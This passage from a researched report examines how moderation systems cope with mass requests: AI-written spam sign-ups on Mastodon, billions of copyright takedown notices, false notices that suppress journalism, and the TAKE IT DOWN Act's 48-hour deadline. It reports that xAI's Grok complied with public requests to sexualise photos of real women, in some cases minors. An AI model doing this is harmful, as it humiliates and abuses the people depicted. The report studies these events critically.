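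Another Mastodon server, Hachyderm, reported somewhat stronger evidence. Its *A Minute from the Moderators* (July 2025) describes a wave of sign-ups with plausible reasons for joining. In some cases the moderators had enough text to confirm that an AI tool had written it, though they added that simple scripts could produce similar answers. Their confirmation also deserves some caution, because Kingsbury argues that nobody can reliably recognise AI writing in such short samples.

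These spammers wanted readers and links, and a single server might receive only one of their applications. But across the network, they made a quick and effective test unreliable, and its replacements take longer. Hachyderm's moderators now message an applicant's existing account to check that the same person owns it. They also approve some suspicious accounts and immediately freeze them, because Mastodon lets people appeal a freeze but not a rejected application.

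### Why small services are more exposed

Large platforms attract far more spam than any Mastodon server, but their staff can compare accounts across the whole service. Meta (2026) reported about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age before use. An administrator who sees only one of those accounts has little reason to suspect it. Administrators recognised the spam campaign that Kingsbury described because every account had the same name and the administrators happened to discuss it with each other. A spammer can easily use different names.

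Small services also have fewer people and less money. Smith estimated for TechCrunch that at most 100 engineers, poorly paid or unpaid, developed the software for the entire fediverse, which had between 1.1 million and 7.4 million monthly users. The flood of February 2024 cost some administrators hundreds or thousands of dollars in server bills. The attackers targeted smaller servers, many of which had no administrator watching. These servers then sent spam to the rest of the network, so even well-run servers received spam because others had left registration open. Volunteers can struggle even without an attack. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025), in *Labour pains*, studied the problems moderators faced when large numbers of genuine new users joined Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter.

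Volunteers with too little time may have to let software make moderation decisions. The administrators of one Mastodon server, frustrated with its moderation tools during spam waves, wrote a script that automatically suspends an account once enough people have reported it (chaos.social's *Automated spam moderation* (2025)). That rule alone would let mass reporters get innocent accounts suspended, so the script gives more weight to reports from the server's own members and acts only if the account also matches known spam patterns. The pattern check protects ordinary users from false reports, but it would probably miss a spammer who uses AI to write like a member.

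Small communities have some defences that a large platform would find hard to adopt, such as meeting applicants in person or asking an existing member to vouch for them. Kingsbury worries that such checks would exclude people who are closeted, isolated or at risk from their own government, and thinks that forums of this kind may become impossible to run within five or ten years. Tim Bray replied that another Mastodon community, of which he is a member, charges $50 a year to join, and that he doubts any existing spam business could survive such a fee. But a payment leaves a record, which a closeted applicant may be unwilling to risk.

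## What have billions of copyright notices shown?

Copyright holders have asked Google to remove more than 21 billion links from its search results. Google keeps up by letting software make nearly all the decisions. A complaint system can evidently handle this volume if people don't have to read the complaints, but nobody knows how many of Google's decisions are wrong, and there is little sign that piracy has fallen. Most senders just want the links removed and gain nothing from overwhelming Google, so this counts as incidental overload. There is little evidence that generative AI caused it.

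### Why hosts remove first

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US law that contains the notice-and-takedown rules, makes it riskier for a host to keep material online than to remove it. A host that loses the law's protection may have to pay $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Under Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, a host that removes lawful material in good faith owes nothing if it follows the counter-notice procedure.

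Search engines risk even less when they act on a false notice. The duties to tell the uploader and to honour counter-notices apply to hosts, and a search engine usually doesn't host the pages it lists. If Google wrongly delists a page, the page's owner cannot rely on the Act's deadline for restoring it.

The senders also risk little. They must state that the notice is accurate, but they swear under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. Section 512(f), the clause on knowingly false notices, covers only damage caused when the host acts on the notice. If the host rejects a false notice, the sender apparently owes nothing for the host's wasted time.

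Even a victim who wins in court may recover very little. Oliver Hotham, a student journalist, had a blog on WordPress.com, which is run by Automattic. He published answers that a group called Straight Pride UK had sent him in a document headed "Press Statement". The group's press officer claimed copyright in the statement, and Automattic removed the post. Hotham and Automattic sued, and in 2014 a federal court in California ordered the press officer, who had not defended the case, to pay $960 for Hotham's time, $1,860 for Automattic's staff time and $22,264 in legal fees. The court refused to award damages for distress, reputational harm or chilled speech. According to *Judge Awards WordPress Owner Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015), these were the first damages awarded for a false DMCA notice.

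The law relies on uploaders to challenge bad removals, but they rarely do. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, acted on 54,357 copyright reports about material it hosted in the first half of 2025 and received four counter-notices, according to its *Transparency Report*. Automattic received six in the second half of 2024, equal to 1.83% of the valid notices. Supporters of the system say these figures suggest that most notices are justified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replies that the process is confusing and that users fear agreeing to be sued in federal court, where even a winning defence is expensive. The low figures are weak evidence that the notices are accurate, because either explanation would produce them.

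The threat of liability weakened in March 2026. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the US Supreme Court overturned a $1 billion jury verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving customers whom rightsholders repeatedly accused of piracy. The Court held that a provider is liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the piracy is not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, warned that internet providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expects no "material shift" in online enforcement and thinks that ignoring notices remains risky. Google is still removing links, and took down about 2.2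 billion between early May and late November.

### How Google handles 14 million links a day

Google received only a few dozen takedown notices in 2008, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. A few years later it was handling 250,000 a year, and in 2025 senders reported more than five billion links, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One notice can list thousands of links, so these figures are not quite comparable, but the growth is still huge. Google's public counter has shown 17.9 billion links since May 2026, when the company stopped updating it. For *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar downloaded the underlying data and found that the total had reached 21.3 billion by 28 November.

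The 2025 figure is about 14 million links a day. Google would need nearly 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year to spend just ten seconds on each link. Google has said little about how it decides what to remove, but TorrentFreak thinks software probably approves each removal unless something is clearly wrong.

| Outcome in 2025 | Share of reported links | What it means |
|---|---|---|
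| Removed | 54% | Google took the link out of its search results |
| Not in index | 35% | Google had not listed the page and blocked it in advance |
| Duplicate | 8% | Somebody had already reported the link |
| No action | 3% | Google saw a problem with the report |

The last row covers only the bad reports that Google noticed, such as those against Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles and government websites, so it is not an error rate. False reports that the software accepted are in the first row, where they look the same as correct ones. TorrentFreak found that Google usually spots errors if the site has a certain audience and reputation, which suggests that errors affecting little-known sites are more likely to be missed.

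The second row reflects automation by both pirate sites and notice senders. Pirate sites often reopen at new addresses with the same contents. The senders' software finds or predicts the new links before Google has visited the pages, and Google puts them on a blocklist so that they never appear in its results. Rightsholders then don't have to wait for each page to be listed, but Google presumably has no copy of the page to compare with the claim.

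Pre-emptive reports have since become more common. Van der Sar found that links missing from Google's index rose from about a quarter of all reports in May 2026 to 54% in November. Much of the increase came from Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Senders reported 194 million links on one pornography site, 1porn.tv, and 98% of them were not in Google's index.

Most of the reported links come from very few senders. Link-Busters, a company that works for major book publishers, reported 3.2 billion links in 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total. It appears to be capped at 10 million links a day, or 70 million a week. On 28 September 2026 it reported 9,994,433 links, and the next day 9,995,385. It isn't clear whether Google or Link-Busters set this limit. If Google did, even an automated system has to limit how many links it accepts.

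Link-Busters then nearly stopped reporting links. It reported 4,116 on 2 October, and its monthly volume fell from about 280 million in September to 94 million in October. Nobody outside the companies seems to know why. The drop equaled about a third of all the links Google received in September, so a change at one company can greatly affect the load.

Such concentration helps Google, because a company that sends millions of reports has a reputation to protect and Google can learn how reliable it is. TorrentFreak says Link-Busters has a good record for accuracy because it reports only a limited group of sites, mostly unauthorised book libraries. Some platforms go further and let rightsholders they trust remove material directly. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) describes such arrangements, drawing on surveys and interviews with nearly three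 dozen online services and notice senders. It also describes a feedback loop in which rightsholders' automated notices pushed services to automate their decisions, which encouraged more automated notices. Services that still relied on people to read notices feared that a sudden surge would force them to buy systems they could not afford.

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, refuses an even smaller share of reported links than Google. It received reports of 254.7 million links between January and June 2026 and accepted 99.71% of them, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. These figures exclude requests that failed a preliminary check, so the true acceptance rate is lower by an unknown amount.

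### WordPress.com, where people read the notices

Automattic's staff read every copyright notice they receive about WordPress.com. In the second half of 2025, they rejected 86% of the 2,431 notices they received. Automattic blames part of the problem on AI, and its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes monitoring companies that use AI to send reports in bulk. One of them, Enforcity, sent 838 reports that the staff could not act on, many of them about content that did not exist. Enforcity kept sending reports after Automattic had repeatedly explained that it did not host the material.

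Automattic suspects that clients pay companies like Enforcity for each report, whether or not it is valid. If so, Enforcity had no reason to want Automattic's staff to fall behind, and this was careless but incidental overload. Automattic did not explain in its statement how its staff recognised the reports as AI-generated.

High rejection rates are much older than these AI tools, however.

| Period | Notices received | Rejected |
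|---|---|---|
| First half of 2017 | 9,273 | 78% |
| All of 2020 | 18,594 | 83% |
| Second half of 2024 | 2,016 | 83% |
| Second half of 2025 | 2,431 | 86% |

The rejection rate rose most between 2016 and 2017, from 42% to 78%. The total number of notices more than doubled, but the number of valid ones fell from 2,342 to 2,040, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Reports Surge in ‘Piracy’ Takedown Notices, Rejects 78%*. In 2020 Automattic again blamed automated senders. Stephen Blythe, who worked there, said that many of their notices were duplicates or concerned content that WordPress.com did not host or had already removed, as TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* reports. Automattic now makes much the same complaint about Enforcity.

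Ordinary software was making absurd mistakes before generative AI. In 2017 Comeso, a German company, sent notices objecting to threads on a forum for fans of the anime series *One Piece* because the threads contained phrases such as "G'day". The forum's operator took them down for fear of legal trouble, and they were still offline when TorrentFreak reported the case. Automattic (2021) reports receiving 2,809 notices from Comeso and 4,259 from 3antS, a Spanish company, in the second half of 2020.

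AI may still have made things slightly worse. If the 2025 total includes all 838 of Enforcity's reports, the company sent about a third of that year's notices. Without its reports, the number of notices would have fallen by about a fifth from the year before, and staff would have rejected 79% of them. So one company using AI can account for the whole increase in volume, but not for the high rejection rate. The volume is also far below its 2020 level. Part of that decline may be due to 3antS changing its process after Automattic complained, though complaints work only with senders who care whether their notices succeed.

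Comparing WordPress.com with search engines exaggerates the difference that human readers make. In 2020, WordPress.com rejected 83% of notices, while Reddit rejected 27% of requests, Google about 10% and Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak. WordPress.com counts whole notices, each of which may list hundreds of links, while the search engines count links. WordPress.com also has no use for notices about pages on other people's websites, which are valid for Google. Careful readers would surely catch some errors that Google's software misses, but the comparison does not show that they would reject 83% of its reports.

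A surge in reports doesn't have to lower their quality either. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, copyright reports about material that Cloudflare hosted rose from 11,508 to 124,872, and the share that Cloudflare acted on rose from 12% to 44%.

Automattic can read every notice because it receives so few. Enforcity's 838 reports came to fewer than five a day. Automattic complains that even these took time away from legitimate notices, and a small team could not read as many as Google receives.

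### How many notices are wrong?

The best evidence on the accuracy of takedown requests dates from 2013. Urban and colleagues took a random sample from more than 108 million requests in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. The requests were sent over six months, and most concerned Google's web search. The researchers and a team of graduate students examined about 1,800 requests by hand, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, which summarizes an earlier paper on the same data.

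Nearly 30% of the requests were questionable. In one out of 25, the link led to something other than the work the sender complained about. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests would have been fundamentally wrong. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the infringing copy clearly enough. One in 14 targeted material that might be fair use, which allows people to copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. Some senders had not updated their software, so they sent requests about sites that had already closed.

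The 30% figure combines very different kinds of fault, so it is not an error rate, though people have often quoted it as one. It includes plain mistakes, such as links to the wrong film, but also requests where a possible fair-use defence means only that the uploader might have won in court, and requests about closed sites, which harm nobody. The share of requests that would have removed lawful material was probably somewhere between 4% and 30%, and the study's data don't support a narrower range.

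In a second sample, from Google's image search, an even larger share of requests, 70%, raised serious questions about their validity, although most came from individuals and small businesses rather than automated systems. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Among the other senders' requests, about one in six raised questions about whether copyright covered the subject, and one in nine raised a question of fair use. Automation increases the total number of errors, but people who write their own notices may well make more errors per notice.

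Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that Google had helped pay for the research and that most of the notices in it had gone to Google. Urban and colleagues had disclosed the funding and said that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. The second objection is more serious, because Google's notices in 2013 may be weak evidence about those other services received.

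There seems to be no comparable audit since generative AI became widely available. CREATe, a British centre for copyright research, keeps a list of studies, and the newest one on accuracy dates from 2021. If one request in 25 still named the wrong content, senders would have made about 200 million such mistakes in 2025. The true number is probably lower, because Link-Busters now sends most of the reports and concentrates on sites that consist almost entirely of pirated books. But even if only one in a thousand removals in 2025 was wrong, Google delisted 2.7 million pages that it should have kept.

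Automattic argues in its *Transparency Report Update* (2025) that mistakes in aggressive automated notices disproportionately harm bloggers, independent creators and small businesses. This fits with Google's apparent habit of treating well-known sites more carefully.

### False notices against rivals and reporters

Some senders exploit the system on purpose. In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. It accused them of opening at least 65 Google accounts and using them to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 links. They apparently wanted to remove competitors who sold similar T-shirts, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that the men used made-up names. Google said in *Taking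 legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the removals had cost businesses millions of dollars.

According to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*, the two men never responded to the lawsuit, and Google asked the court to stop the notices but did not seek money. In September 2024, the Californian court ruled for Google without a trial in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) and barred the men from sending more false notices. The order may have little effect on people in Vietnam who ignored the case. A T-shirt shop has little reason to sue if a company with Google's resources could get no more than this.

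The 117,000 links were a large number for the victims, but at the 2025 pace senders report that many to Google in about 12 minutes. The two men therefore did not need to overload Google. Its software was already approving most removals without human review, because legitimate senders had made the volume too large for people to check. Overload that nobody intended can thus help hide deliberate abuse.

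A single copyright notice may be enough to suppress a news story. On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette, a British magazine about journalism, reported that a company called Clickout Media had been buying news websites and using their standing with Google to promote online casinos. The article disappeared from Google's results within days, according to Ponsford (2026) in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*. An anonymous sender had filed a notice claiming that Press Gazette copied the article word for word from The Verge, a technology site. The Verge's article was a different piece, about Google's measures against similar practices. The sender also got a follow-up story on another site removed, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story*.

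Google restored the Press Gazette article by 31 March, but by then most of the people likely to search for it had probably done so. In June, Google removed a second Press Gazette article that criticised Clickout Media after another false notice. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that this notice came in the name of "DRF Corporation" and claimed that the magazine had copied a Reddit post, which was in fact unrelated. Google restored this article too, after a few days. Nobody has established who sent either notice. Techdirt thought the first one read like a chatbot's work, but angry legal prose is poor evidence that AI wrote it.

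Similar notices have targeted reporting in other countries. In Malta, people falsely complained that news organisations had plagiarised articles about the former head of Vitals Global Healthcare. *Whitewashing the web*, published by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, cites investigative journalists who call such complaints a "mercenary industry". Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, reported in *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) that nonexistent companies were sending Google false notices on a large scale. It began investigating after somebody tried to have its own article about a fake public-relations firm removed.

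Waugh writes that Google is removing thousands of articles in response to such notices. The number is very hard to check, because a successful fraud looks like any other removal until somebody notices that the article is missing. Google says it cannot always verify whether a request is accurate. Southern (2026) points out in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* that a page can disappear before anybody settles the dispute over it. Section 512(f) offers little help against a sender the victim cannot identify.

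### Did piracy fall?

Google's figures cannot be used to measure piracy. The number of reports goes up when there is more piracy, but also when senders get better software or report the same material at several addresses. The fall in reports in October 2026 is not evidence of less piracy, since one sender, Link-Busters, accounts for it.

The figures suggest that the most heavily targeted sites adapt. Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books and papers, appears three times among the ten most reported sites of 2026, under addresses ending in .gd, .gl and .pk. Van der Sar counted between 83 and 85 million reported links for each. The similar counts suggest that rightsholders had to report much the same catalogue three times. Google removed at least 90% of the links for each address, so the notices achieved their legal purpose, but the books remained on the site.

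Delisting also does little to deter the people who run such sites. They lose some visitors but pay no fine, and a new address costs them very little. Rightsholders told Urban and colleagues that notice-and-takedown was central to their work but frustrating to use against large-scale piracy.

Removals could still reduce piracy by making pirated books harder for casual readers to find. Link-Busters' sudden slowdown is a chance to test this. From 2 to 6 October 2026 it reported fewer than 25,000 links a day, down from about 10 million, and its volume stayed low and erratic through November. If removals keep readers away, visits from Google to the book sites should have risen during those weeks. The rise might have been small at first, because links Google had already removed would have stayed out of its results.

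## Can a 48-hour removal rule withstand mass requests?

A platform can meet a 48-hour deadline during almost any surge of requests if it removes all reported content without checking it. The US law that sets this deadline for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) often makes that the platform's safest course. A flood of false requests therefore mainly threatens people who post lawful pictures, while a flood of new images mainly threatens victims, who have to find and report each one. The deadline has applied only since 19 May 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of how platforms are handling it.

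### What the law requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a crime and a removal duty. Publishing NCII can bring up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry material from their users, and to any that regularly publish NCII. Internet providers, email services and sites that mostly choose their own content are exempt. The Act has no exemption for small sites or non-profits, so the duty may well apply to the volunteers who run Mastodon servers.

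Only the person in the picture, or somebody acting with that person's authority, may file a request. It must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information.

Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A request from an impostor is presumably invalid, but the Act includes no guidance on how a platform should recognise one.

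The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's warning letter template (2026).

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no counter-notice process and no penalty for false requests, while Section 512, the copyright law, offers some protection of both kinds. The Act does not require platforms to tell uploaders about removals. It also shields platforms from claims over pictures they remove in good faith, even if the pictures turn out to be lawful, provided the facts made a violation "apparent".

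Whether the removal duty covers AI-generated pictures is not entirely settled. The criminal part of the Act names "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a court could read this difference as allowing platforms to leave forgeries up. But the Act also defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the duty covers forgeries too, and the FTC tells businesses that it does.

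### What a platform risks by waiting

If the platform ignores a request, its expected penalty is at most the chance that the request is valid times the maximum penalty of $53,088. For a request with a 1% chance of being valid, that is about $531.

Removing the picture costs the platform (1 − p) × W on average, where p is the chance that the request is valid and W is the platform's loss from taking down a lawful picture, perhaps because the uploader leaves. If p is 1% and W is $5, removal costs $4.95 on average. With W at $5, the platform should remove any picture if the request has more than about a one in 10,600 chance of being valid.

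Mistakes in careful review can cost a platform far more than moderators' wages. Suppose a moderator costs $1.60 per decision, never removes a lawful picture, and wrongly rejects one valid request in 20. Those rejections alone expose the platform to 0.01 × 0.05 × $53,088, or about $26.54 per request, more than 16 times the moderator's wages.

These figures assume that the FTC catches every violation and always imposes the maximum penalty. The FTC can do neither, because it too has to work case by case. The word "reasonably" may also excuse some honest mistakes. The table shows how the platform's best choice changes with the chance that a violation leads to the full penalty.

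| Platform's response to a request with a 1% chance of being valid | Penalty certain | Penalty in 1 of 100 violations | Penalty in 1 of 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $530.88 | $5.31 | $0.53 |
| Review it | $28.14 | $1.87 | $1.63 |
| Remove the picture unseen | $4.95 | $4.95 | $4.95 |

Reviewing requests is the cheapest choice for a platform only when it expects enforcement somewhere between strict and almost nonexistent. If it expects strict enforcement, it saves money by removing pictures without looking at them, and if it expects almost none, by ignoring victims. The exact thresholds depend on invented costs, but a higher penalty does not necessarily lead to more careful decisions.

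During a surge, a platform may not have time to review every request. The four moderators at the imaginary photo-sharing site from the first section can together judge 800 items a day, or 1,600 in 48 hours. If 10,000 removal requests arrive at once, 8,400 will still be unreviewed at the deadline, even if the moderators do nothing else. If 1% are valid, those 8,400 include 84 requests from real victims, and the site risks penalties of up to $4.5 million. It could avoid the penalties by deleting all 8,400 pictures, but 8,316 of them should have stayed up.

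The deadline therefore changes who is harmed by a backlog. Without a deadline, reported pictures stay online until moderators review them, so an abuser can delay a picture's removal by burying the victim's request under false ones. This tactic fails if the site deletes everything it cannot review in time, but then someone can get other people's lawful pictures removed by sending more requests than the moderators can read before the deadline.

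Software can help against some of these attacks. A nudity detector could reject thousands of requests to remove news photographs in seconds. Consensual pornography is much harder to protect, because a picture rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

A platform that deletes pictures without looking at them may also lose the Act's protection, since it has no facts that make a violation apparent. But the uploader would have to sue to establish this, and few people would sue over one picture.

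A shorter deadline makes it easier to overwhelm reviewers with requests. The number needed is roughly the number reviewers can judge per hour times the hours they have. India cut its deadline for removing intimate images from 24 hours to two in February 2026. Under a two-hour deadline, 67 simultaneous requests would overwhelm the imaginary site, compared with 1,600 under the 48-hour American rule.

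Britain's Online Safety Act relies more on supervising each platform's overall system than on fixed deadlines. Ofcom, for example, required websites to assess their risk of carrying illegal content (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, 2026). A regulator that looks at the whole system can forgive a few late decisions during a surge of requests. But the British government has also been moving towards a fixed limit, and in February 2026 it announced plans for a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images.

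### Warnings about false requests

Critics predicted abuse well before the removal duty took effect. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepted that NCII is a serious harm but called the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Stop The Take It Down Act*, warned that people could use false reports against sex education and reproductive health information.

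Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that short deadlines, large fines and immunity for wrongful removals all push platforms to "just remove it". She worries most about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech.

President Trump added to the political worries when he told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself". Mary Anne Franks, who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against image-based abuse, fears that the FTC will spare the worst large companies and pursue unpopular platforms, perhaps including Wikipedia (Feiner, 2026, *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*). Such selective enforcement does not require a flood of requests, but it would make floods more effective against the platforms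 that feel threatened, because they have the most reason to delete pictures without reviewing them.

The FTC's guide also encourages platforms to make requests easier to send by accepting them directly from the page with the picture and providing an easy route for people without an account. Indicator checked 16 services in the week before the deadline and found that five had no reporting form for logged-out users, although two of the five promised one from 19 May.

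Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is US law* points out that if a removal form requires an account, a victim in acute distress may have to create one first, and perhaps hand over sensitive information to prove their age. But dropping that requirement also spares attackers the work of obtaining accounts in bulk.

### Why victims' advocates wanted a deadline

Before the Act, platforms could ignore victims at little risk. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images through two channels. X removed none of the images reported through its intimate-image process within three weeks, but acted quickly on copyright complaints. The audit covered only one platform, but it is strong evidence that X could find and delete the pictures. X plausibly responded differently because only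 the copyright complaints carried a legal threat.

Some advocates think platforms should hide reported pictures before verifying the reports. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab highlights work by researchers who criticise large platforms for leaving the pictures visible while they check. A few more days online would harm many victims more than a few days' removal would harm the owner of a lawful picture. Pfefferkorn criticises the Act but agrees that it could do a lot of good, and in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* she describes victims' fear that anybody who searches for their name will find the pictures.

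Neither point requires the removal to be final. A platform could hide a picture immediately and still let the uploader contest the decision, which would address part of the critics' concern. But appeals would add work during a flood of requests, and some abusers would use them to stay in contact with a victim or delay a final decision.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Act (Ortutay, 2025, *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight ‘revenge porn’*). It provides some protection against false requests because it limits who can file, requires a signature and contact details, and punishes only a failure to comply reasonably. The FTC's guide tells platforms to explain to requesters why they have left a picture up, so the agency evidently expects some refusals. Locals, a platform for online communities, warns in its *Notice Process for Reporting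 of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions* that it may not act on requests from people who are neither in the picture nor authorised by someone who is.

These rules for filing a request should stop careless complaints and complaints from people who aren't involved. They do much less to stop liars, who can type a false name and open an email account. Demanding proof of identity would stop more of them, but it would force victims to send personal documents to a site that is already hosting their intimate pictures.

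### The flood of Grok images

The largest known flood of sexualised images came a few months before the removal duty took effect. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let its chatbot Grok edit pictures on X (formerly Twitter). Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

Fontana and colleagues describe the work this saved. Previously, someone who wanted such a picture had to get a suitable program and a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and then find somewhere to publish it. On X, the photograph was often there already, and a single public request both generated the image and published it.

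Feiner reports that the New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok shared in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. At 200 decisions per moderator per day, X would have needed 1,000 moderators to review them all. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images, including some of children.

The practice continued after the peak. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated a picture. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as complying with a request for non-consensual intimate imagery. After combining the model's labels with human annotation, the researchers estimated the true number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations analysed. The gap suggests that a platform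 relying on such a model alone would remove many pictures by mistake.

About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and 23% were private individuals. In 42% of the abusive conversations, users asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. Users often proceeded in small steps, asking for a more revealing outfit, a different pose or a more transparent fabric.

This means the Act does not cover many of the images. Pfefferkorn notes that bikini and lingerie pictures, however humiliating, technically fall outside its definition of intimate imagery. A platform may still remove them under its own rules, but it has no legal deadline for doing so.

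Many of the people who made these images presumably wanted to humiliate the women in them. But nothing suggests that the makers wanted to exhaust X's moderators, so any strain on those moderators was incidental overload.

The European Commission responded by opening a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026, citing the risks of manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. US police arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them to NCMEC, according to Techdirt. Victims sued xAI, which in turn sued one of its users. Techdirt also reports that Minnesota banned tools that "nudify" people and that xAI went to court to block the ban.

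Musk at first treated the trend as a joke, replying "perfect" when Grok put Musk's head on a picture of a man in a bikini. He later said that people who used Grok to make illegal images of children would "suffer consequences". X also moved image generation behind a paid tier. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit's argument that this move made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

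If a similar flood happened today and the victims filed removal requests for 1% of the 1.8 million images, X would receive 18,000 requests in nine days. If all were valid and X ignored them, the maximum penalty would be about $956 million, so X would have a strong reason to act.

Victims would still have a lot to do. If someone posts 50 copies of one picture, the victim has to report only one, because the platform must look for the other 49. But if someone asks a chatbot for 50 different pictures, the victim has to find and report them all. The duty to remove "known identical copies" does not clearly cover even a slightly altered version. Pfefferkorn thinks victims may struggle to keep up, but sees no way other than their reports for a platform to know for sure that a picture is not consensual pornography.

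### What has happened since May 2026

Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May it opened a complaint website for people whose requests platforms had ignored (FTC, 2026). The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC did not formally find in the letters that any company had broken the law.

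The FTC's complaint website could also become a bottleneck. Each report can cover up to five images on one platform, according to an FTC video, so a victim with 50 different images would need ten reports. The agency was still inviting complaints in September (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). If investigators fall behind, platforms are less likely to be penalized and have less reason to respond to victims.

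Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals and dedicated websites. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, welcomed these first seizures as evidence that the government is enforcing the law (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, 2026).

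In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the Act. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that his crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Since the Act allows at most three years for a single offence, his sentence is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender can expect.

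There is much less evidence about removal requests. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many they receive, reject or later reverse. Pfefferkorn urged companies to add these figures to their transparency reports by the end of 2026. There seems to be no public count so far, and no well-documented flood of false requests. The lack of documented floods is only weak evidence that they are rare, because successful false requests are as hard to detect as successful false copyright notices.

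The Act's passage did not noticeably deter people who make sexual fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, before the removal duty applied. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such material, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers compared the forums' sections for fakes with a mix of other pornographic sections, weighted to match the fakes sections' earlier activity. One forum's fakes section then received about 737 more posts a week than expected from this comparison, and 4chan's section for adult requests received about 3,294 more.

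This does not establish that the Act made things worse. Activity on the first forum began to rise in March, weeks before the vote, and some of the increase may have come from MrDeepfakes users who moved when that site closed. But if the Act were a strong deterrent, activity should have fallen. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that create these images, found that users know the Act targets platforms and people who share the images. The Act does not stop people from requesting them or teaching others to make them.

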